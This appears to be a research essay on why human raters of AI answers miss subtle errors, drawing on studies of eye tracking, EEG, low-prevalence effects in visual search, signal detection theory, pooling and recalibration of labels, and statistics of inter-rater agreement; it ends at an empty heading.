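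Researchers seem less swayed by surface features when they judge answers about scientific literature. For *SciArena* (2025), 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, voted on such answers after an hour of training. The number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039, against 0.209 in Search Arena, and citations that didn't support their claims lowered an answer's chances of winning (−0.154). In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the comparisons and found that the researchers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall, and that length had no significant effect. These results suggest that expertise weakens the influence of surface features, but the SciArena team also had the answers rewritten in a uniform plain style, which left fewer such features to influence anyone.

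Expertise doesn't always help raters notice errors in a fluent answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), academic researchers judged four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. They tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, and they rarely reported irrelevant material. One question asked about a UNESCO charter that didn't exist. Google's Gemini correctly said so, then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the field, and no evaluator objected. The study is small and mostly qualitative, with three evaluators and two analysts, all from the six-person research team. No comparison group saw the same answers with fewer references or less text, so the study can illustrate raters' reliance on length and references without measuring how strong it is.

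### Three ways to miss an error

A rater may not look at the error, may look at it without recognising it, or may recognise it but judge it too minor to report. For example, suppose a Python function returns `[[]] * n`. One rater might skip the line. Another might read it but not recall that it creates `n` references to the same list. A third might see the problem but let it pass because the user only asked for empty lists.

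The probability of a report is the product of three probabilities:

P(report) = P(look) × P(recognise, given a look) × P(report, given recognition)

In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, 100 were flawed and the rater caught 30. Suppose the rater looked at the error in 80 of the flawed answers, recognised it in 40 and reported it in 30. The 70 misses would then be 20 errors never seen, 40 seen but not recognised, and 10 recognised but dismissed as minor. Many other combinations give the same total, so a miss rate alone can't show where the process failed. This matters because persuading raters to read every line wouldn't help with the 40 errors that they read but didn't recognise.

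The distinction comes from radiology. As *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains, Harold Kundel and colleagues recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They called a miss a search error if the eyes never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if they landed on it only briefly, and a decision error if the radiologist looked at it for longer but still didn't report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the line between the last two at 600 milliseconds. By that measure, about 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

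Those shares probably don't carry over to text, since they vary widely even within medicine. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that search errors were almost non-existent in one kind of virtual colon examination. Outside medicine, Nir, Auerbach-Asch and Deouell (2026) had people look for easily recognisable objects in a display for *Fixated but Failed to See*. People didn't recognise a target on 26.2% of the occasions when their eyes landed on one. The paper puts the range across earlier studies at 2% to 34%.

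Gaze data can show whether a rater looked at an error, but they are much worse at showing whether a rater who looked at it failed to recognise it or decided to ignore it. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* warns that a single time limit may misclassify misses, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The same would apply to text, where a misspelled name and a faulty inference take different amounts of thought. Asking raters to mark everything that seems odd, and only then to say how serious it is, would be a more direct way to find the errors they dismiss.

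Some errors are omissions, so the answer contains no wrong words for a rater to notice. For example, a summary might describe a kingdom without mentioning that it is in a video game. The evidence of the error is in the source text, so a gaze study would also have to track whether the rater read the relevant part of it.

### What raters read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that raters leave parts of an answer unread. In the study, 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of AI answers, with three people on each pair. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, which gave a rough record of what they read. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. On average they skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

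Raters may miss an error in the last few sentences because they have already decided. The mouse-tracking record is imperfect, though, since it counts a word as read only if the mouse stays on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and readers pass over short words such as "the" more quickly. Participants who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58% and 57%). De Langis and colleagues didn't test whether participants caught factual errors, so their study can't show how many errors participants missed because they skipped words.

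Other studies of gaze and AI text have the same gap:

- Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people rating pairs of answers, and found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected ones. Participants could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge.
- He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, used gaze to predict which of two short texts 38 students would prefer. They left out mathematics and code.
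- The researchers behind *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) told users to ask non-factual questions, which leaves little room for factual errors.
- *EMTeC* (2024) covers ordinary reading of machine-generated text. Readers answered comprehension questions and rated how difficult the texts were, but they didn't choose between answers.

No gaze study appears to have tested whether raters catch known subtle errors in AI answers during their normal work. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues mention a 2023 gaze dataset designed for detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. The code-review experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* used planted faults, but in human-written code.

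### Brain responses to errors that people miss

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) while 27 people, mostly students, checked descriptions of photographs. A small AI model had written the descriptions and made the errors on its own. In each of 120 trials, a participant looked at a photograph for six seconds, read one sentence after it disappeared, and said whether the two matched. Half the sentences contained a hallucination. The words appeared one at a time for three quarters of a second each, so participants could hardly skip the wrong one.

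Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. Their accuracy on the different kinds of hallucination implies that each person missed about 7 of the 60 false sentences and marked about 12 true ones as false.

When participants caught an error, the wrong word produced a stronger average brain response than correct words did. The difference began within about a tenth of a second, in a period that researchers associate with attention, and continued through later periods associated with fitting a word's meaning into its context and re-examining it. When participants missed an error, the response didn't differ significantly from the response to correct words in any period or brain region. A computer program could use the brain recordings to tell caught errors from correct words with high accuracy, but it did little better than chance at telling missed errors from correct words.

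These results suggest that people can read a wrong word without the brain responses that usually accompany detecting an error. That matches looking without recognising, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers don't start checking when text is fluent and coherent. The evidence is limited, though. Each person's average covered only about seven missed errors, so it is noisy, and the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences. Brain responses at around 400 milliseconds, the period associated with meaning, also didn't differ reliably between missed and caught errors, so the brain may have partly registered the mismatch.

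It is also unclear what caused the misses. Noticing an error may itself produce the strong response, so a weak response may be a result of missing the error rather than the cause. Memory may also explain some misses, since a participant who hadn't taken in how many objects the photograph contained had nothing to compare a wrong number with, however attentively they read the sentence.

### Attention, knowledge or time

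The main alternative to the salience hypothesis is that raters pay attention but lack the knowledge or time to recognise errors. Time was short in Hosking and colleagues' experiments. They told the raters who marked errors to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of texts. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, even a fully attentive rater couldn't have read the request and both answers, checked each answer for up to ten kinds of error, and looked up every claim.

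Lack of time can't fully explain why raters miss errors. Saunders and colleagues' raters had no time limit, and McAleese and colleagues' programmers typically spent most of an hour on each program, yet both groups missed planted errors. Lack of time is still partly compatible with the salience hypothesis, which is about what raters neglect when they can't check everything.

Lack of knowledge is harder to separate from lack of attention as a cause of missed errors. Raters who don't know a fact and can't look it up have to judge a claim by something else, and a confident tone may be the best evidence available. They could read every word closely and still trust assertive answers more. We would therefore expect both the effect of tone that Hosking and colleagues found and the contrast between Search Arena's general users and SciArena's researchers under either explanation.

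Knowledge isn't always enough to catch an error, however, as D'Aprano's misreading of the Python manual showed. The participants in the EEG study needed almost no specialist knowledge, and they too missed errors, though memory may have been the cause. There is fairly good evidence that superficial features influence ratings. It is plausible but unproven that they do so by drawing attention away from errors.

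An experiment could test this by putting the same false claims into assertive and cautious answers. Some weeks earlier, raters would take a general quiz that included the relevant facts, to show who could have recognised each error. Half the raters would then see some true and some false sentences highlighted for checking. If raters who knew a fact missed the error in plain text but caught it when it was highlighted, the problem would be attention. If a reliable source helped raters who had failed the quiz question but highlighting didn't, the problem would be a lack of knowledge.

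## Do raters miss more errors when errors are rare?

Whether a rater reports a suspected error depends partly on how common the rater expects errors to be. If nearly every answer so far has been sound, an odd-looking line of code is probably sound too. For twenty years, psychologists have found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, but hardly anyone has looked for the same effect when people rate AI answers.

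### Separating ability from caution

Signal detection theory treats a rater's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones and their readiness to report errors as two separate things. It assumes that each answer arouses some level of suspicion in the rater. The levels for sound answers form a bell curve, and those for flawed answers form another of the same width but with a higher average. The curves overlap because some sound answers look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The rater reports an error whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

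Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A criterion of zero means no leaning either way, and a positive one means that the rater wants more evidence before reporting. Both come from the hit rate (the share of flawed answers that the rater reports) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound answers that the rater reports):

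d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the point with that proportion of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The rater in the hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers caught 30% of the flawed answers and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones. Since z(30%) is −0.52 and z(2%) is −2.05:

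d′ = −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53

c = −(−0.52 − 2.05) / 2 = 1.29

This rater misses 70 of the 100 flawed answers mainly because they are cautious about flagging errors. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the rater would catch 78 of the flawed answers instead of 30, but would also flag 200 of the 900 sound ones instead of 18.

Caution about flagging answers can be reasonable, since the strict rater makes 88 errors of judgment in the batch and the neutral one makes 222. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that minimises total errors is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is the prevalence of flawed answers. For this rater, that is 0 when half the answers are flawed, 1.44 when 10% are, and 3.0 when 1% are. At 1%, a rater using this criterion would catch only about one flawed answer in eighty. The best criterion is lower if misses do more harm than false alarms. At 10% prevalence,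 it is zero if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Rare targets in image search

Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of the low-prevalence effect in 2005. When they cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show the effect too.

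*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people did when targets were rare, usually 2% to 5% of cases, with how they did when targets made up around half. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. They seem to have been about as good at telling targets from other things, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

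The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because most feedback in a low-prevalence task confirms that there was nothing to find. The interval around the 0.97 is wide (0.08 to 1.86), but the result matters here because raters of AI answers may seldom learn whether a particular verdict was correct.

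The effect can reverse when people get no feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time, they widened a category to include borderline items as its members became rarer. A rater who sees fewer and fewer errors might likewise begin to report trivial flaws as errors. When researchers withheld feedback in tasks with cancer cells and road hazards, however, the bias toward "nothing there" disappeared without reversing.

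Another possible explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others, and nobody received feedback. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence explained little more once the model included mind wandering.

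The title overstates the conclusion, which is that prevalence probably also has some direct effect. Models without a direct effect did only slightly better than models with one. The researchers also didn't control when people's minds wandered, so the study can't establish that wandering caused the misses. Mind wandering increased false alarms as well as misses, which suggests a loss of sensitivity, but the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity when targets were rare. Mind wandering and prevalence itself may well both cause misses, and they call for different remedies. Shorter sessions might help a bored rater but would do little for one who has correctly learned that errors are rare.

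### Labelling rare cells

The evidence closest to raters' work comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 users judged whether each white blood cell they were shown was a "blast", which in this task meant a cancerous cell.

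Users got no feedback on two thirds of the images, and 20% of these were blasts in every condition. For the other third, users saw the correct answer after each image, and their results on these images decided the prizes. The researchers made 20% of the images with feedback blasts for some users and 50% for others. They also had some users answer yes or no and others give a probability on a slider. DiagnosUs randomly assigned its users to the four resulting conditions.

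When blasts made up 20% of the feedback stream, users missed around 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. The midpoints of these ranges give a d′ of 1.47 and a c of 0.42, so these users were about as sensitive as the hypothetical rater but much less cautious. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback stream, misses fell and false alarms rose with both forms of answer, bringing the two rates much closer together.

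The experiment can't show that the feedback itself caused the change, because balancing the feedback stream also raised the share of blasts among all the images a user saw, from 20% to 30%, and changed what the prizes rewarded. Users who answered yes or no competed on accuracy, and in the 20% stream a user who said "no" to everything would score 80%. A user with the typical error rates above would work much harder and score only about 82.5%. In the balanced stream, always saying "no" would score 50%. A company that pays raters for plain accuracy on a realistic batch may therefore be giving them a reason to overlook rare errors.

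Epping and colleagues then pooled nine users' answers for each image. When users answered yes or no and 20% of the images in the feedback stream were blasts, pooling cut false alarms below 3% but left misses at 28%. Voting cancels mistakes that only a minority makes, but the users all leaned toward "no", so the majority often missed blasts too. If nine independent people each have a 12.5% chance of a false alarm, the majority raises one only about 0.2% of the time. If each has a 40% chance of missing a blast, the majority still misses 27%.

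Pooling can even add misses. If each of three independent people is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. The majority of a larger group is right even less often. In an earlier laboratory experiment that the paper reanalyses, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the miss rate rose when Epping and colleagues pooled seven students' answers.

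Recalibration worked much better. It uses the images with known answers to learn how far people's probabilities are off, then corrects their other answers by the same rule:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability of a blast and f is the corrected one. A larger α pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, and a positive β raises them all. In one example from the 20% condition, roughly 75% of the images to which the pool gave a probability between 29% and 43% were blasts. Setting α to 2 and β to 2.25, for illustration, turns 36% into 75% but leaves 10% almost unchanged.

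Correcting each user's answers separately backfired, raising individual misses to around 60%. But when the researchers pooled the answers and then corrected the pooled result, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The users' probabilities already contained the information needed to detect the errors, but they fell on the wrong side of 50%.

The researchers trained image classifiers on the various labels, and the classifiers largely repeated the pattern. Those trained on the pooled yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missing from the labels.

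### What countermeasures cost

Adding known targets is another way to make targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students searching for letters, mixing displays with known targets, called probe trials, among the real ones. In the first experiment, adding 50 probe trials to 250 real ones raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Students found more of the real targets and took about 8% longer to decide that a display had none. In a later experiment with two possible targets, misses fell from 32.0% to 24.4%.

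False alarms didn't measurably rise, but they were so rare in this task (usually under 2%) that the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity or criterion. A letter T is also easy to confirm once someone has looked at it. Countermeasures tend to have bigger drawbacks when targets are ambiguous. Kunar and colleagues showed mammograms to people without medical training, after adding a cancer to 4% of the images. The effect sizes below are differences between groups of 20, measured in standard deviations.

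| Countermeasure | Task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False feedback that the person misses too many cancers | Mammograms | Lower by 1.63 | Higher by 1.29 |
| False feedback that the person makes too many errors of both kinds | Mammograms | No significant change | Higher by 1.03 |
| A signed pledge to do one's best | Letters | Lower by 0.79 | No significant change |
| A signed pledge to do one's best | Mammograms | No significant change | No significant change |
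| A text stressing the medical importance of the task | Mammograms | Lower by 0.87 | No significant change |

With groups this small, even a moderate effect could fail to reach statistical significance. False alarms in the letter task, for instance, differed by 0.52 standard deviations between those who signed the pledge and those who didn't. Money can also reduce the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues cite one experiment that reduced it with rewards for correct answers and penalties for misses, and another that did so with high rewards for finding the rare targets.

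A more serious limitation for anyone checking AI answers is that probes may help only with the kind of target they contain. When Becker and colleagues had students search for both T and O but used only one of them in the probes, detection improved only for that letter, by 0.82 standard deviations. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often in the probes. Planted arithmetic slips might therefore help raters find other arithmetic slips but not a line of Python that returns n references to one list. Probes without feedback still helped with the more frequent target, and feedback seemed to extend the benefit to the less frequent one.

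People still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they had to wait before answering or were shown which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. The effect disappeared when researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. But it returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Raters could similarly be asked to pick the most doubtful sentence in an AI's answer. That might direct their attention to the right place, but someone would still have to decide whether the sentence was wrong.

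A company could also select raters who are good at catching rare errors. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students on visual search and found a correlation of 0.67 between their performance when half the displays had a target and their performance when only 10% did. A short test with many errors might therefore identify such raters.

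### Does the effect carry over to reading?

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of flawed AI answers, or of faulty programs, and measured how many subtle errors raters then miss. The nearest direct test with text used news headlines. In a large survey experiment reported in *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, and in a replication with payments, people saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. Based on a model of the decisions, the researchers attribute this to people's first intuitions adapting to the mix of headlines. This is good evidence that prevalence affects judgments of truth as well as searches for shapes. But a headline is a single claim, and its reader doesn't have to find one false step in a long answer.

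Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that a low share of phishing emails can influence how people classify their messages. But their participants detected phishing at close to chance level in every experiment, so the results are weak evidence about people who are competent at the task.

One reason to expect a weaker effect in the rating of AI answers is that raters often compare two answers, which doesn't require a threshold for calling an answer flawed. In signal detection theory, a rater with a d′ of 1.53 who knows that exactly one of two answers is flawed, and picks the more suspicious one, is right 86% of the time, however strict their criterion is. Ordinary comparisons are less favourable because raters are asked which answer is better, both answers may be sound, and a friendly tone may outweigh a slight suspicion of error.

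On the other hand, the effective prevalence of a subtle error may be lower than the overall error rate suggests. If people adjust to each kind of target separately, as the probe experiments suggest, a rater who sees conspicuous errors all day may still treat a particular subtle error as something that never happens. Some studies of raters, including those by Kamoi and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, used batches in which at least half the items were wrong. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, people in everyday rating work probably catch fewer errors than those studies imply.

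### When models make fewer errors

A better model produces fewer flawed answers, which gives a rater less reason to check each one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works this out for an AI reviewer that checks AI drafts against companies' financial statements. Looking up one line takes 3 minutes, and a missed error loses 10 hours. In one test, nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so a full check takes 27 minutes and saves time overall only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. Below that rate, a sensible reviewer checks less. With three lookups, the reviewer caught 48% of the errors, and with one it caught 32%. When told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted. Human raters face the same trade-off between checking time and missed errors, but this result isn't evidence of how they respond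 to it.

Suppose the model behind the hypothetical batch improves until only 10 of the 1,000 answers are flawed. If the rater still catches 30% of flawed answers and flags 2% of sound ones, they make 3 correct reports and about 20 false alarms, whereas 30 of their 48 reports were correct before the improvement. A rater who hears that most of their reports are wrong will probably become more cautious. If they halve their false alarm rate to 1% and their sensitivity stays at 1.53, they catch 21% of the flawed answers, down from 30%.

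The remaining errors may also be subtler, as OpenAI reported of ChatGPT, which would lower sensitivity itself. With a d′ of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the rater catches only 9% of the flawed answers, or about one in the batch, and raises ten false alarms. Automatic tests that remove the easy errors before a rater sees the answers could also lower sensitivity, even if the model hasn't changed.

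Users are still much better off, since about 9 errors get past the rater instead of 70. But the ratings are now a poor guide to the model's remaining errors, because ten of every eleven reported errors aren't real.

Errors can stay common in the batches that raters see even as the model's overall error rate falls. Developers can choose questions hard enough that the model still often fails. They can also mix in planted errors, if those resemble the errors the model makes. However, neither method makes a subtle error easier to recognise.

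## What does an agreement figure tell you, and what does it hide?

Companies that collect ratings usually don't know which answers in a batch are flawed, so they can't count the errors their raters missed, but they can measure how often two raters give the same verdict. Low agreement is a warning sign, but it may come from a missed error, an unclear task or a difference of taste. High agreement is reassuring only if the raters didn't all overlook the same errors.

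### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of disagreement in two large collections of paired AI answers. In MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, four raters chose between the answers in each pair. In HelpSteer2, with about 12,000, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference.

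The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disagreements in each collection. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more disagreements from each to see whether they could apply the list consistently.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
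| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts and garbled text | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. Length is the most common cause. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53, and a sensible person could prefer either.

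Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from mistakes by raters. That seems right for these collections, which consist mainly of open-ended requests from real users. But the 14% and 24% are not miss rates, because an error that every rater overlooks causes no disagreement and never enters the sample. The error category also combines raters who missed an error with raters who saw it and thought it unimportant. The researchers could have missed errors too. If one rater rejected a long answer because of a false date in the fourth paragraph, a researcher who didn't notice the date might attribute the disagreement to length.

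The percentages are also imprecise. Even if they come from 100 examples per collection, the standard errors for the error category are about 4 points. The three researchers' chance-corrected agreement on the exact set of causes was only about 0.6.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

Some researchers argue that disagreement is information worth keeping. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Two raters who accept different years may both have a good reason, and a majority vote would discard one of those reasons.

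Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge three AI answers to each of 107 questions, mostly about matters of value. Three people judged the answers to each question and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer.

We can't tell from that figure whether several views were well supported or participants were generally willing to accept answers. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, any given answer would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons, some of which drew on local or practical considerations, are better evidence that the differences were meaningful.

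The argument is strong for questions of value and ambiguous requests, but not for questions of fact. Most ratings of AI answers involve both kinds of question, so a single agreement figure for "overall quality" mixes missed errors with differences of taste.

### Asking raters to check their own labels

One way to separate mistakes from legitimate variation is to show raters their earlier verdicts and ask whether they still stand by them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

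In one pair, the first sentence says that certain colonists "made little effort" to convert local people in Asia, despite the Jesuit presence. The second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One rater plainly made a mistake in writing that the second sentence follows from the first, and on review all four raters rejected this, including the one who wrote it. In another pair, the question is whether newspaper inserts that might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two others thought the rater's explanation for it made sense.

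Raters rejected 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 11%. As a result, 188 of the 500 sentence pairs had at least one label that lost the support of everyone who had given it. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after removing labels that raters withdrew, and 0.69 after removing those that most of the other raters rejected. The last increase is partly automatic, because removing labels that other raters reject is bound to raise agreement. The pairs were also unusually contentious, because they came from a collection chosen for disagreement among earlier raters. Even after the other raters' review, pairs kept an average of 1.28 different labels, so mistakes explained only some of the disagreement.

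Self-review is weak at catching subtle errors because a rater who doesn't know a fact probably still won't know it three months later. Of 153 "neither" labels that failed review, 92 failed only because colleagues objected.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same data to split labelling errors into those due to the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting habits, and passing lapses such as those from tiredness. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance that their model assigned to items, raters and rounds. When they instead defined an error as a label that the same rater later rejected, almost all the variance they could assign was between raters. The apparent cause of the errors therefore depends heavily on whether the consensus or the rater's own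 later judgment defines an error.

Chew and colleagues also report that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled, but that figure is an odds ratio. In their model, the probability of mislabelling rises from about 6% to 35%, which is closer to six times. They identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, so the result is partly circular. If all the raters make the same mistake, the model counts their consensus as correct.

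### Unclear tasks and unstable verdicts

The wording and format of a task can create disagreement even when the answers and the raters stay the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge pairs of AI answers for 720 conversations, with two students per conversation. Each student judged their pairs twice, once by scoring each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two directly. The instructions were deliberately vague and didn't define "quality".

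When comparing answers directly, two students made the same choice 59% of the time. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. Changing the format therefore reduced exact agreement about as much as changing the student, although the gap was wider after correcting for chance (0.40 between students, 0.50 for one student across formats). The pairs of answers that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in each format. If the disputes had come from the answers themselves, the same pairs should have caused strong disagreement in both.

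Small changes in the wording of instructions can also affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the instructions lowered chance-corrected agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same.

Having people repeat the same task shows how much of the disagreement comes from each person's own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own past questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so small a sample the gap could be chance.

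If each person had a fixed preference but reported the opposite 20% of the time, the formula that Dekoninck and colleagues applied to proof graders would give a match rate of 68%. Two different people with identical preferences would also match only 68% of the time. This is a simplification, because some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, but it shows why agreement between raters on close comparisons can be low even when they have the same preferences.

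Ratings on a scale appear somewhat steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two answers were and later repeated 24 of the judgments with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters repeated their score 82% of the time, but the test repeated only five questions. But Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

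A repeat test, in which a rater assesses the same items twice, can't detect a mistake that the rater makes every time, such as skipping the last paragraph. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) makes this point about an AI model that assessed the same 50 scientific papers twice and repeated itself more closely than human raters did. A model can be very consistent because it has the same bias on every run.

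### What each statistic counts as chance

Percent agreement, written Pa below, is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It depends on how ties are counted. When people compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two raters agreed 44% of the time if their verdicts had to match exactly, and 90% of the time if a tie counted as compatible with either side.

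The larger problem is that raters who don't read the answers can also agree. If two people each flag 10% of answers at random, they give the same verdict on 82% of them, almost always by both passing the answer. Chance-corrected statistics allow for this with a common formula:

agreement beyond chance = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement that luck would produce, and a negative result means that the raters agreed less often than that. The statistics differ mainly in how they calculate Pe. For two possible verdicts, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of answers that each rater flags and p the average of the two:

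| Statistic | Pe | What counts as chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Each rater flags answers at random but at their own usual rate |
| Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | All raters flag answers at random at the group's average rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Nearly the same as for Fleiss' kappa | Someone draws two verdicts at random from the pool of all verdicts |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | Raters toss a coin on some answers and judge the rest correctly |

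Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three raters judge an answer and two of them flag it, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the answer contributes 1/3 to Pa. With only two raters, Fleiss' kappa is the same as Scott's pi, an older statistic.

Krippendorff's alpha is usually written as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. It differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa because it calculates chance disagreement by drawing two verdicts from the pool without putting the first back, which makes little difference in a large batch. Alpha works when some raters skip some answers, and on a scale from 1 to 5 it can treat a gap of one point as milder than a gap of four. Weighted versions of kappa also account for the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues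 report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Correcting for chance can change an agreement figure a little or a lot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text-labelling work of 14 earlier studies. People looking for negative campaigning agreed 98.7% of the time and had a chance-corrected alpha of 0.869. Across all 14 studies, half the tasks had an alpha below 0.4, with an average of 0.28.

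Researchers often describe these numbers using Landis and Koch's scale, which calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

### Two raters and 1,000 answers

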